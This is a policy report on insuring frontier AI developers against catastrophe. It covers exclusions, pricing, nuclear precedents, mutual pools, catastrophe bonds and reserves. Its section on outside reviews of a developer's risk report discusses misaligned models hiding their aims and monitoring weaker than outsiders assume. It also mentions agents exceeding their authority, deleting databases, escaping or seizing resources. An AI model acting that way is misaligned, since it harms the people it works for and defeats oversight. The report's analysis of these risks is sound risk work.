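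New insurance products mostly serve companies that use AI. The insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy from January 1, 2027 that covers incidents in which their AI agents exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Such a policy might pay for a deleted database, but it would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer.

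Other insurers are preparing to withdraw. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three optional exclusions from Verisk. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The second excludes only claims for advertising and similar personal injuries, such as defamation, and the third applies to finished products and completed work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further by excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved.

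By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests, according to a count cited by CSIS. Insurers have so far withdrawn less coverage than these figures suggest, because they don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG has said it has no plans to use its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of the exclusions as limited.

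Marsh, the largest insurance broker, does not want insurers to adopt AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. Studer did accept in the letter that autonomous agents create new risks which brokers, insurers and clients would have to work out together.

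For now, most policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risk. Aon puts more than 90 percent of insured AI risk in this "silent" category. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that a general liability policy typically covers any "occurrence" that injures someone, so it covers a new danger until the insurer excludes it. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurers may owe money for losses they never considered.

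Silent cover doesn't make a developer safer, because the premium doesn't depend on how safe its AI is. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, called the risks "largely unpriced" and estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, the figure in the running example. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the report. Some people in the industry dismissed such warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

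Silent cover also doesn't extend to most catastrophes. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Cyber insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies, but a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 available for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Some of these policies also exclude losses from a single AI failure that affects many customers.

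Some industry officials want a federal backstop to pay for losses too large for insurers. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one in stages, on the model of nuclear power. A backstop would allow more coverage, but governments can be slow to agree on such schemes. By January 2023 policymakers had been discussing a backstop for cyber insurance for at least a decade, and Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* argued that they still had to settle which incidents it should cover.

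### What catastrophe cover would cost

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a frontier developer might be able to buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and cover for technology companies' professional errors 0.3 to 3 percent. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. These are informal estimates rather than quotes, but they fit OpenAI's reported $300 million and Kalinich's remark about a single loss of $400 million or $500 million.

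Trout instead infers his figure of $20 billion for the most that commercial insurers could cover from the largest liability and property policies he could find, which cover airlines and nuclear operators for a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, and he doubts that any company's total exceeds $20 billion. The figure is therefore roughly what insurers can cover for dangers they have known for decades. Without government pressure, they would offer a frontier developer today about a fortieth of that.

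American property and casualty insurers could pay a $20 billion claim with less than 2 percent of the roughly $1.1 trillion they hold beyond what they expect to owe. But that money also backs all their other policies, which Trout roughly estimates provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total. Insurers would rather not commit a large share of it to one customer whose risk they can't measure.

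Insurers may charge a premium of 6 to 10 percent even if they think a catastrophe is much less likely than that. In the shared-model example, a 1 percent risk led to a 9 percent premium because most of the premium paid for keeping money available for claims. If an insurer held the full $20 billion for one developer on the same terms, it would charge $1.8 billion a year at a 1 percent risk and $1.7 billion at 0.5 percent. The developer would save $100 million by halving its risk, the same amount as under a policy that cost only $200 million. An expensive policy may make a developer reconsider the whole business, but it gives no extra reward for safety unless the discount grows with the price.

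### How insurers coped with earlier catastrophes

Insurers have had to price several other dangers from few past losses. Trout reviews four and concludes that insurers do well with dangers they have recognised, even if they can't measure them precisely, but badly with dangers they have overlooked.

COVID-19 is the clearest comparison because it hit both insurers who had planned for a pandemic and insurers who had not. Life insurers include epidemics in their models, and European solvency rules require them to hold money for one. They came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen months of lockdown and took heavy losses. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that they did not.

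Nuclear insurers priced a known danger with almost no accident data. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they were allowing for a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual events found that the insurers' figure had been closer.

This is impressive, though it may slightly overstate the insurers' accuracy. Premiums also cover expenses and the cost of holding capital in reserve, so the risk they imply can be higher than the insurer's real estimate. The 1981 study also came two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident. The surcharges that insurers' engineers recommend correlate with federal inspection reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is better evidence that insurers can tell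 riskier plants from safer ones.

Nuclear insurers have been careful about how much they risk. Adjusted for inflation, the most they will cover at a nuclear site has barely grown since 1957.

The record of cyber insurance is less clear. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims that year, well below what they could afford. Claims then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and so counts those losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber attacks. But Schwarcz and Wolff describe a wave of ransomware that began to surprise insurers in 2019, before the pandemic. Attackers routinely change their methods, and an insurer that cannot keep up with them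 has not priced cyber risk well.

Terrorism insurance was the clearest failure. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion, at the time the largest insured loss in history. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

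Insurers already had a precedent for this danger, though Trout treats it as one they had failed to imagine. In 1992 and 1993 the Provisional IRA bombed London's financial district, and reinsurers withdrew from British terrorism cover. The British government had to help set up a pool, Pool Re, to keep central London insurable. American insurers had eight years to learn from this and plainly knew that terrorists could destroy expensive buildings, but they still included terrorism cover without charging for it. Silent AI cover is in much the same position today.

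Insurers may refuse to cover a danger even when they recognise it. Early nuclear insurers would not offer affordable cover on their own, and insurers withdrew terrorism cover after 2001 as soon as they understood the size of the risk. In both cases, cover became widely available only after the government stepped in. A law that required AI developers to buy insurance nobody would sell would in effect ban frontier development.

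### How well an outsider can judge a model

For frontier AI, the hardest danger to price is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The argument rests on eight claims, most expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behaviour.

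An insurer would have to turn a phrase like "very unlikely" into a probability. If it chose a 1 percent chance a year of a full claim on $20 billion of cover, the fair annual premium would be $200 million. If it chose 1 in 10,000, the premium would be $2 million.

METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, checked Anthropic's argument in October. In a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low. This was their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic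 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. An insurer could demand better access before agreeing to cover a catastrophe. In November METR published a second assessment, which used extensive non-public data to examine the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

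The two reviews show that a skilled outsider can reach a useful judgment about today's models. But the October judgment depended on the models' limited abilities, and each new model may be more capable. A one-year policy sold in July would probably cover models that nobody had assessed when the insurer set the price. The October review also gives an insurer little basis for rewarding good alignment work. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, the premium should rise as they become stronger, and a developer that had aligned its model well could not yet prove it deserved a discount.

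### Whether a cautious price would be enough

Trout replies that a crude price can still do some good. Even if insurers cannot tell how careful a developer is, they can base its premium on its size and where customers use its products. That premium would make the developer pay something now for catastrophes it would rather ignore, and would discourage it from deploying its models too widely or too fast. A government agency that tried to measure the risk would face the same difficulty as an insurer.

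Suppose an insurer thinks the $30 billion developer's yearly chance of a full claim is between 0.2 and 3 percent. To be cautious, it assumes 3 percent and charges $600 million a year for $20 billion of cover. The premium is proportional to the computing power the developer uses, so using a tenth less would save $60 million a year. The $300 million of safety work would halve the chance of an accident but save nothing in premiums, because the insurer could not see its effect. The developer might therefore become smaller, but it would have no more reason than before to do the safety work.

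The insurer could instead make that safety work a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to confirm each login with a second device. But nobody can yet specify what a developer would have to do to meet a condition requiring research into whether a model is hiding its aims.

Cautious pricing can also do harm. If the true chance were 0.2 percent, the fair premium would be $40 million, and the developer would be paying 15 times that amount. It might abandon work that was worth its risks, and a start-up might have to close. Rivals could also undercut a cautious insurer, so cautious pricing would last only if there were a single insurer or if all insurers were equally worried.

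Even a cautious insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster that would leave no one to make a claim. Trout accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover extinction, and Bloomberg Law calls insurance largely irrelevant to harm on a civilisational scale. Insurers might also be unable to pay claims after a disaster that people survived, if it destroyed the value of the shares and bonds they held.

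An insurer can even reward the wrong precaution. A change to a model might halve the chance of an ordinary catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 percent but raise the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer covering $20 billion in losses would offer a discount of $100 million a year for this change, although by Jones's figures the added risk of death would cost Americans about $3.4 trillion.

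Like Weil, Trout expects precautions against insurable disasters to help prevent uninsurable ones with the same causes. Where the causes differ, insurance premiums would not reduce the risk of extinction, and Trout wants the government to charge developers for that risk directly.

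## How compulsory insurance for AI developers could be designed

In the running example, safety work costing $300 million a year would halve the 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. That work pays for itself only if courts are sure to hold the developer liable and the developer has to pay for at least $60 billion of the damage. The developer owns $30 billion, so a policy priced according to risk would have to cover the other $30 billion. If the insurer sold the policy at cost, the premium would be $300 million a year before the safety work and $150 million after it. The developer would save $150 million a year in premiums and another $150 million in its own expected losses, which together equal the cost of the safety work.

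No developer has a financial reason to buy this $30 billion policy voluntarily. It would pay out only after an accident had taken everything the developer owned, so the owners would pay the premium but the money would go only to third parties. A law could require developers to buy it, but Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, and he expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million today. The law would therefore have to specify where the rest of the money comes from.

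### Two mandates compared

Trout sketches a weak mandate and a strong one to show how much depends on the details.

| Term | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent product accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
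| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic harm from AI agents |
| Who may provide the cover | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captive that insures only its parent |

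Cover would be easy to find under the weak mandate. Several insurers would compete, and some would charge too little in order to win customers and collect claims data. Most would wait to learn about the risk from losses, which is reasonable for chatbot errors but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. Even if they covered catastrophes, another $100 million of cover would make the safety work in the example worth only $500,000 a year more to the developer.

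The strong mandate does only slightly better on this measure. A $2 billion policy would raise the yearly value of the work from $150 million to $160 million, a little over half of what the work costs. Trout's case therefore has to rest mainly on what an insurer with $2 billion at stake would do besides set a price. He expects it to study how a catastrophe might happen, because waiting for one would be too expensive, and he suggests that the law also require it to search systematically for new threats. The existing market provides some support for this. The Hindustan Times reports that insurers often simulate how frequently an AI model makes errors before they sell a policy. Even a policy much smaller than the possible loss can therefore bring in an outside examiner.

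Trout heard from insurers that premiums would be 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with $20 million for the risk alone in the example. Trout thinks the major developers could afford this.

The ban on captives matters most for the richest companies, which Trout expects would otherwise insure themselves. Suppose the developer in the example moved $10 billion of its $30 billion into a captive and bought a $10 billion policy from it. Victims could still collect only $30 billion, the safety work would still be worth $150 million a year, and nobody outside the company would have checked its estimate of the danger. A captive sells only to its parent, so it has little reason to protect its credit rating by refusing a risk the parent wants to take.

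The ban on self-insurance would require a company such as Alphabet to pay an outside insurer to carry a risk it could carry itself. In return, the company would get a second opinion on that risk from the insurer, which would lose money if it were wrong. Trout also argues that if the largest companies insured themselves, start-ups would have to look for cover in a market without its biggest customers.

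### A mutual or a compulsory pool

The strong mandate would bar developers from operating uninsured or using captives, and they could not find $2 billion of cover on the ordinary market. Trout suggests that the developers could form a mutual, or the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool through which it requires insurance companies to cover a risk together. He wants governments to encourage the mutual while threatening to set up the pool. A mutual should charge less, since it returns any surplus to its members, and developers could lend it their engineers. He expects a compulsory pool to charge more and probably do less to prevent accidents.

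Either body would probably be the only insurer of this risk, which should encourage it to fund safety research, because no rival could wait for it to make a client safer and then offer that client a lower premium. How much research it funds would depend on the policy limit. Suppose a project costing $50 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points at each of five developers, averting $500 million of expected harm a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit for each developer would save only $10 million a year in expected claims and would reject the project. With a $20 billion limit, it would save $100 million a year and fund it.

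A mutual might fund the project even at the lower limit, because its members also have their own assets to protect. If each of the five members had $30 billion in assets, the project would save them another $150 million a year in total. This incentive is a better reason to prefer a mutual than its lower premiums.

Members of a mutual may also be able to discipline one another. The reactor owners' mutual, NEIL, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. OpenAI seems less likely to accept this from a body that Google and Anthropic partly controlled, because frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas American utilities mostly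 served separate regions.

A mutual insurer pays claims with its members' money unless it buys reinsurance. To pay $30 billion for one of five equal developers, each of the other four would have to contribute $7.5 billion, a quarter of everything it owned. If the accident came from a flaw in a training method that all five used, several of them might need payouts at once.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

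The American nuclear industry already combines private insurance with a fund that competing companies must pay into after an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that victims would be compensated and to limit the new industry's liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
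| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, from yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if the first two layers are not enough | 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

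A retrospective premium is a charge due only if there is an accident. Owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money in the second layer. One of the 95 reactors has closed but still takes part.

The Act also makes the reactor's owner responsible for all the damage, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers can commit their money to one policy without facing nuclear claims under others. Trout wants AI law to do the same by making the developer alone strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

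According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for the first layer of nuclear cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the policy limit. Trout's informal quotes for AI catastrophe cover are roughly 30 to 45 times higher as a share of the limit. Nuclear insurers also began with almost no loss data, so AI cover might become cheaper with experience, although AI models change much faster than reactor designs.

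The first layer also worked as intended in the one American accident that seriously tested it, at Three Mile Island in 1979. During the accident, insurers' adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million by the time the last case ended in 2003, about half of the $140 million of private cover available at the time of the accident. No American accident has reached the second layer.

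The second layer compensates victims but gives each owner little reason to prevent an accident. A standard certificate in the Code of Federal Regulations divides the excess losses in proportion to the most that each owner could be charged, regardless of fault. After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million, and owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor, with the same charge for the damaged reactor as for any other. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of this accident by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1 million a year to society but would save the owner only $10,000 a year in retrospective premiums.

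Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions, private insurers inspect their plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close. An AI scheme that copied only the insurance arrangements would leave out much of what keeps reactors safe.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability is a subsidy, as its critics say, because every year it saves reactor owners the premium for insuring damage above the cap. Defenders used to reply that the cap had cost taxpayers nothing, since no accident had ever exceeded it. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), answers that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be subsidising him whether or not he crashed.

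The size of the subsidy is much less clear. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from what owners paid for limited cover to the price of full cover, and estimated the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor a year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and correcting the error reduced the estimate to about a tenth. Heyes distrusts both figures, including his own, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster. He thinks neither insurers nor economists know them.

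The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* started from engineering studies instead. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, when liability was capped at about $10 billion, and calculated that even a premium ten times as large would raise the cost of power from a new plant by only 1 percent. The estimate is hard to follow, because the main accident it describes, which does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, would account for only $15,000 a year, and the rest would have to come from accidents it does not describe. Such low odds also look optimistic after Fukushima, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

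Whether a liability cap subsidizes an AI developer depends on how much the developer owns. If a developer had $30 billion of assets and $30 billion of cover, a $60 billion cap would cost victims nothing, because they couldn't collect more than that without the cap. But Alphabet could pay for the whole $100 billion accident, so the same cap would save it an expected $400 million a year (1 percent of the $40 billion above the cap) and reduce what the safety work is worth to the company from $500 million to $300 million. To avoid weakening any developer's incentives, a cap has to be higher than what the richest developer could pay.

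Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which more liability would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful, and he counts this as a reason for a cap. But he also thinks competition may be leading companies to deploy AI too fast and too widely. If so, less development would be part of the benefit of more liability.

A cap may also outlast its purpose. Heyes notes that Price-Anderson was meant to protect an infant industry for ten years. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.

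### Making rivals pay for the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme without an insurer, in which the other frontier developers would pay the remainder if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it all. American states already run a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers cover the policies of one that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

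Suppose there are five identical developers, each with $30 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. After an accident, the developer responsible would lose its $30 billion and the other four would pay $17.5 billion each. Victims would recover all their losses. But the responsible developer would lose no more than it would today, so the safety work would still be worth only $150 million a year to it.

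The developer's rivals would now want it to do the work, because halving its risk would save each of them $87.5 million a year. Their combined saving of $350 million, plus the developer's own $150 million, equals the full $500 million that the work is worth to society. If each rival contributed $40 million, the developer would have to pay only $140 million, and all five would save more than they paid.

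Friedman expects agreements of roughly this kind, in which developers audit each other and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. He thinks the scheme would also reduce the pressure to race, since a rival's recklessness would become expensive. It would help with research spillovers too, because a developer that gave away a useful safety method would lower its own share of future bills. But each rival would prefer the other three to contribute the $40 million. The rivals would also need to see enough of the developer's internal work to confirm it had spent the money as promised, which is the information a competitor most wants to keep secret.

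A better formula could make these bargains unnecessary. In the example, each developer expects to pay $700 million a year for its rivals' accidents. If its share depended on its true risk, halving that risk would reduce its share of each bill from a quarter to a seventh and its expected payments to $400 million. The safety work would then be worth $450 million a year to it, more than it would cost. But under a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue, the safety work would not change its share. Friedman compares his formula to the one that sets American banks' payments for deposit insurance, but regulators have far more experience of what makes a bank fail than of what makes an AI model dangerous.

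Friedman would normally make rivals pay only once the responsible developer had nothing left, so that the scheme creates no new moral hazard. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy what remained of it. One alternative is to make rivals cover damages above a fixed sum. If that sum were $10 billion, the safety work would be worth only $50 million a year to the developer, unless it had to repay its rivals later, as Friedman suggests it might.

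The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. As Friedman acknowledges, rivals have nothing to fear if courts rarely hold the first developer liable. The scheme treats rich and poor developers differently, since Alphabet would cover the liabilities of start-ups that could never cover its own. Alphabet would then have good reason to watch start-ups closely, but just as much reason to want them out of the industry.

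### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose their money, which would go towards paying for the damage. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. A regulator could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

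The bonds raise the money before an accident, so victims would not have to rely on an insurer or a rival developer staying solvent, but this cover is expensive. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the sum covered each year. At that rate, $30 billion of cover would cost $3 billion to $4.2 billion a year. The AI Frontiers proposal would start much smaller. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million, and the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

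A high price could have an advantage here, because in this formula the payment is a multiple of the expected loss, so the discount for safety is multiplied too. If investors added five times the expected loss, the developer in the example, with a 1 percent risk, would pay 6 percent a year before the safety work and 3 percent after it. On $5 billion of bonds it would save $150 million a year, as much as it would on $30 billion of insurance sold at cost. Together with its own $150 million, that saving would just cover the cost of the work.

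This is a best case, because the whole market might not exceed $5 billion and investors would have to recognise that the work had halved the risk. If they demanded the extra return because they did not understand the risk at all, the safety work would earn no discount. AI Frontiers would tie part of the payment to a "Catastrophic Risk Index" that independent assessors would compile for each developer. Organisations such as METR already run some of the tests it would use. Like an insurer, though, the assessors could probably reward good containment long before they could reward better alignment.

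Any bond must also define exactly which event makes investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm. Using total losses across the industry as the trigger would avoid arguments over which company was to blame. But, as AI Frontiers concedes, it could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, since its own bond might pay for someone else's accident.

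A related proposal for "AI risk bonds" would let each developer choose its own trigger. Its advocates expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow or too vague. A vague trigger might well worry investors, but a narrow one should please them because they would rarely lose their money. Victims need a broad trigger, so the law has to define the trigger if the bonds are meant to satisfy a legal duty.

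Investors may also be reluctant to buy the bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall on the same day that the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane barely affects the stock market. They could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors had no idea how great the danger was.

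### New entrants and collusion

Trout's strong mandate would not apply to most AI companies. If governments extended it to smaller developers, he would let the required cover grow with the scale of their activity. That would keep premiums affordable, but it would require the least cover from the developers least able to pay for a catastrophe themselves. Friedman points out that a rule based on a model's size can become outdated when new designs reach dangerous capabilities at a smaller scale. A threshold based on capability would be better in principle, though harder to apply.

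If the law required developers to join a mutual run by today's leading developers, the mutual could keep newcomers out by rejecting them, overcharging them or demanding safeguards that only a large company could afford. Trout mentions regulating premiums as one protection. Lawmakers could also require the mutual to accept any developer that met published conditions, or let a rejected company buy cover from a compulsory pool.

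Antitrust law might discourage developers from cooperating on safety at all. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of cooperation are legal. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but he favors writing an exemption into the law to remove any doubt. Such an exemption should be narrow, covering discussions of how to test dangerous models, for example, but not discussions of prices.

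Trout warns that a single insurer covering every developer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's normal practices undemanding, since courts judge negligence largely by those practices. The insurer might even oppose a member that wanted to raise standards, though it would still help the worst members catch up with the rest. Under strict liability, low standards would not protect the insurer from claims, which is one reason Trout wants strict liability to accompany the mandate.

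Insurers might also lobby against expanding liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. Courts in many places award higher damages when a defendant is insured. If that happened with AI, compulsory cover would raise both the damages developers expected to pay and their ability to pay them.

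### Developers abroad and open models

A developer could move abroad to avoid buying insurance, but it would probably still want American customers. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply whenever a model was available in the state or someone there used it, and whenever the harm happened there, wherever the developer was based. A developer could not avoid the bill with a contract that sent disputes to arbitration or to another country's courts. An insurance mandate could use the same test and make cover a condition of selling in the state. This would also solve a problem with liability alone, because victims could collect from a local insurer even if the developer kept all its assets overseas.

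It would not work against a developer with no interest in the market. A model trained and sold only in another country could still escape, or help someone carry out an attack abroad, and victims would be no better off than they are today.

Open models are harder to insure. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor its insurer can monitor or withdraw the copies. The model bill imposes five years of liability, and a one-year policy would leave four of them uncovered if the insurer then declined to renew. A mandate would therefore have to make developers buy all five years of cover before release. If the chance of a full claim were 1 percent a year, five years of cover for $30 billion would cost about $1.5 billion in advance, before adding anything for expenses or uncertainty, and few companies would pay that for a model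 they meant to give away.

Such a rule might end the open release of the most capable models. This would be the right result if the expected harm exceeded the benefits. But most users of an open model pay the developer nothing, so even an accurate premium could stop some releases that were worth the risk.

### What the law requires now

No law appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, finds that the strictest American state proposals failed to gain support, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. Illinois's new law, for example, requires audits and incident reports but not insurance.

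Congress has been discussing other measures. In September 2026 Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The terms Reuters described did not include insurance, and President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Easier lawsuits would make developers more likely to be held liable but would not increase the amount they could pay.

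Driverless cars are the main AI product for which insurance is already compulsory. Before testing them on public roads, a manufacturer must show under California's Vehicle Code that it can pay $5 million through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's insurer to compensate people injured while the car is driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

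These rules suit a product whose accidents are frequent enough to be counted and usually injure only a few people. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that the remaining risk of physical harm from AI products varies from case to case and is insurable, so companies can reasonably include the cost of cover in their prices. He proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no need to go to court. But California's $5 million would cover only 1/20,000 of the $100 billion accident, and its rule allows the self-insurance that Trout would forbid. Under the U.S. Code, self-insurance also counts towards a reactor's first layer of protection, so in this respect Trout's mandate for AI would be stricter than the nuclear law he based it on.

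## Reserves and bonds held against future harm

If no insurer will sell a developer $30 billion of coverage, a law could require the developer to hold the money itself. The law would have to define what counts as holding it, because "reserve" can mean four different arrangements, two of which set nothing aside for victims.

### Provisions, trusts, surety bonds and capital

An accounting provision is an entry in a company's books for a loss it expects. American accounting rules require one when a loss is probable and the company can estimate its size, such as when the company is about to settle a lawsuit, but not for a 1 percent chance of a disaster. The entry lowers reported profit, but the cash stays in the company's ordinary accounts.

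A ring-fenced trust holds money that a trustee may pay out only for a stated purpose. A surety bond is a promise by a bank or insurer, the surety, to pay up to a fixed sum if a company fails to meet an obligation. The company pays a yearly fee for the bond, but unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety can demand that the company repay whatever it pays out.

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of funding that a company must get from its owners rather than from lenders. A bank that makes $100 of ordinary business loans might have to raise at least $8 of that from its owners, who would absorb the first $8 of losses. The bank can lend out the $8 like the rest instead of keeping it in a vault.

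| Type of reserve | Who can use the money before an accident? | What happens if the company goes bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting provision | The company, for anything | Victims share whatever is left with other creditors |
| Ring-fenced trust | Only the trustee, for the stated purpose | The money normally stays out of other creditors' reach |
| Surety bond | The company keeps its own money, apart from any collateral the surety demands | The surety pays up to the limit, then joins the creditors |
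| Capital requirement | The company, if its total capital stays above the minimum | The owners lose their stake first, and victims share the rest with other creditors |

A capital requirement suits a bank better than an AI developer. Many of a bank's borrowers still repay their loans after the bank fails, but an accident that led to claims against an AI developer could also destroy much of the developer's capital.

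### What a reserve would change in the running example

If the $30 billion developer put all its money into a trust, it would still have only $30 billion to lose, so the safety work would still be worth $150 million a year to it, half of what the work costs. But the trust could help victims. If the developer also owed $60 billion to cloud computing companies and every claim ranked equally, the victims of a $100 billion accident would receive less than $19 billion of its $30 billion. With the trust, they would receive all of it. The trust would also stop the developer from spending the money before the accident.

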